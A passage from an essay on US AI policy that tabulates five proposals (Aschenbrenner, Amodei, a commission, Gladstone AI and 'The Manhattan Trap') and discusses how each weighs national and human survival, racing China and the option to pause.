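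Ordinary regulation therefore works best if AI advances slowly or governments start early. It is a poor plan for an emergency, though it might make one less likely.

### The five proposals side by side

The table compares five of the main texts. Gladstone AI's entry is the plan by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, and the last entry is the paper by Futerman and Katzke.

| Text | What is threatened | By whom or what | Proposed measure | What a lead is for | China's place |
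|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The United States, the free world and humanity | China, new weapons, and AI that people can't control | A government project that merges the labs | Winning, and slowing down if safety requires it | A rival to beat and then offer a deal |
| Amodei | Democracy and humanity | Authoritarian states, abuse of AI by the powerful, and misaligned AI | A coalition of democracies, chip controls and private labs | Military superiority, and a buffer for more careful work | A rival to keep short of chips, though safety talks are possible |
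| The commission | American military and economic leadership | China | Federal contracts and priority orders | Staying ahead | A competitor supposedly racing to AGI |
| Gladstone AI | The United States and humanity | Chinese spies, a Chinese superintelligence, loss of control, and insiders who seize power | A guarded project with shared authority | Beating China while keeping the option to stop | A spy and saboteur whose work America should delay |
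| *The Manhattan Trap* | The survival of states and of humanity | War, loss of control and tyranny, all made likelier by a race | Mutual restraint with verification | A general lead in technology is useful, but a race to superintelligence invites attack | A rival with its own reasons to hold back |

The commission's proposal is the only one of the five that doesn't present humanity's survival as at stake. It is also the only one that doesn't treat AI itself as a possible danger, so its only use for a lead is to stay ahead. It includes no safety measures because its measures address only the threat it describes. If that threat is China overtaking America, contracts and faster deliveries are sensible responses, and a rule for pausing would only get in the way.

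The funding Aschenbrenner proposes and the rivalry with China he describes would make a coherent program on their own, and Congress could carry it out with contracts and laws it already understands. His reasons for slowing down are harder to turn into a budget request, so people who summarize his proposal may leave them out. When any proposal appeals to the survival of both the nation and humanity, they may leave out humanity's for the same reason.

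Amodei, Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers warn of threats to both humanity and the United States. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Amodei and many others signed in 2023 mentions only humanity and no rival country. Naming both causes no difficulty as long as the same policy protects both. Better security for model weights, for example, makes it harder for China to copy a model and for terrorists to misuse it.

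The two aims conflict when the country in front has a reason to stop and its rival does not. Suppose tests suggest that an American project may lose control of its next system, while China is two months behind. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States would almost certainly keep racing, and he doesn't say it should stop and let China pass. Amodei would support a full pause only if China joined it. The Harris brothers want both the option to halt and a long lead, but they don't say which should take priority. The commission did not consider the question.

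*The Manhattan Trap* rests its case for restraint on each country's own survival, so it doesn't call for America to accept defeat either. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) similarly argues about nuclear weapons that a policy that ignores humanity's survival also undermines national security, because a nation can't outlive a catastrophe that destroys civilization.

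None of the five argues that the United States should lose to China for humanity's sake. They differ mostly in how likely they think each disaster is and whether they expect China to hold back if America does. A writer can therefore favor restraint while caring only about the United States, or favor racing out of concern for all of humanity. This weakens the link Futerman drew between what a writer wants to protect and the policy that follows. The link is strongest for the commission, which never mentioned one of the dangers and so could hardly plan for it.

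Futerman's change of approach supports this. In July 2024 he urged the AI safety community to present superintelligence as a threat to humanity. By December he and Katzke were addressing governments that care mainly about national survival, and arguing that they should hold back too. The second argument is more likely to persuade the Pentagon, but it works only while racing looks dangerous for America. If officials came to believe they could hide a project from China or shoot down every missile, they would lose part of their reason for restraint, and the danger that nobody could control the AI would be as great as before.
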